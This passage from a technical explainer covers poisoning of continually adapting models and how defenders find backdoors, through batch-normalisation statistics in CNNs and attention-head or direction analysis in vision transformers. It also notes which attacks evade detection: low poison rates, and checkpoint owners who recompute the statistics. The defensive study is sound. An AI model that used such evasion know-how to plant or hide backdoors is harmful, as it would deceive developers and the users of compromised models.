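A model that updates its weights during use is still exposed to poisoning, whatever normalisation layers it uses, because all users share the weights. Changes to the weights can also outlast a batch. In *R.I.P* (2024), a black-box attack on continual adaptation, the attacker picks a class and the model's decision boundary shifts over hundreds of adaptation steps. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) raises a similar concern about federated learning when each client adapts the model to its own data. It is hard to judge how large this risk is without batch normalisation,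 because the attacks measured above all targeted batch-normalised networks.

### Looking for backdoors in the statistics

Activation statistics can also help a defender. In 2022, Zheng and colleagues used them to look for backdoored units. Their method relies on batch normalisation, which stores a summary of the training data, including the poisoned examples. A developer who has some clean images can compare the activation statistics of those images with the stored ones, channel by channel.

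Suppose one channel responds to a trigger. On clean images its values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and on triggered images the value is 10. If 5% of the training images carried the trigger, the stored mean is 0.5 and the stored variance is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10² − 0.5² = 5.7

This is nearly six times the variance on clean images, so the channel stands out. The developer can remove it and check whether accuracy drops.

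At a poison rate of 0.05%, the stored variance is 1.05. Estimating the variance from 1,000 independent clean values gives a standard error of about 4.5%, so a 5% difference could easily be due to chance. Attacks that need few poisoned examples are therefore the hardest to detect this way.

Distribution shift causes the opposite error. If the developer's clean images come from a different hospital, many channels will differ from their stored statistics even if nobody has tampered with the model. A channel for a rare dog breed could also look suspicious if the clean images don't include that breed. If the developer has already replaced the stored statistics to adapt the model, the evidence is gone. The comparison offers no protection against someone who controls the checkpoint, because they can edit the weights without changing the stored statistics, or recompute the statistics on clean images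 before publishing.

The method does not apply directly to transformers with layer normalisation, which store no such summary, so defenders have to examine the activations themselves. *DetectViT* (2026) looks for triggered inputs by comparing a vision transformer's attention heads, the parts of each layer that combine information from different patches of the image. An unusual pattern of disagreement between heads suggests a trigger. For three attacks that use a visible patch, a single measure of consistency detected triggered inputs almost perfectly. The signals were stronger in later layers. This kind of test detects a triggered input when it arrives, but it doesn't show beforehand whether a model is safe to deploy.

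*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) studies backdoors as directions in a transformer's activations, each of which can involve many units. For one attack, the backdoor began to take effect around the fifth or sixth layer on every dataset tested, and two other transformer designs gave similar results. Checking units one at a time could miss such a backdoor. If a trigger moves each of 900 independent units by 0.1 standard deviations, no single unit looks unusual, but the activations move √900 × 0.1 = 3 standard deviations along the combined direction. The defender has to know which direction to measure to detect this shift.
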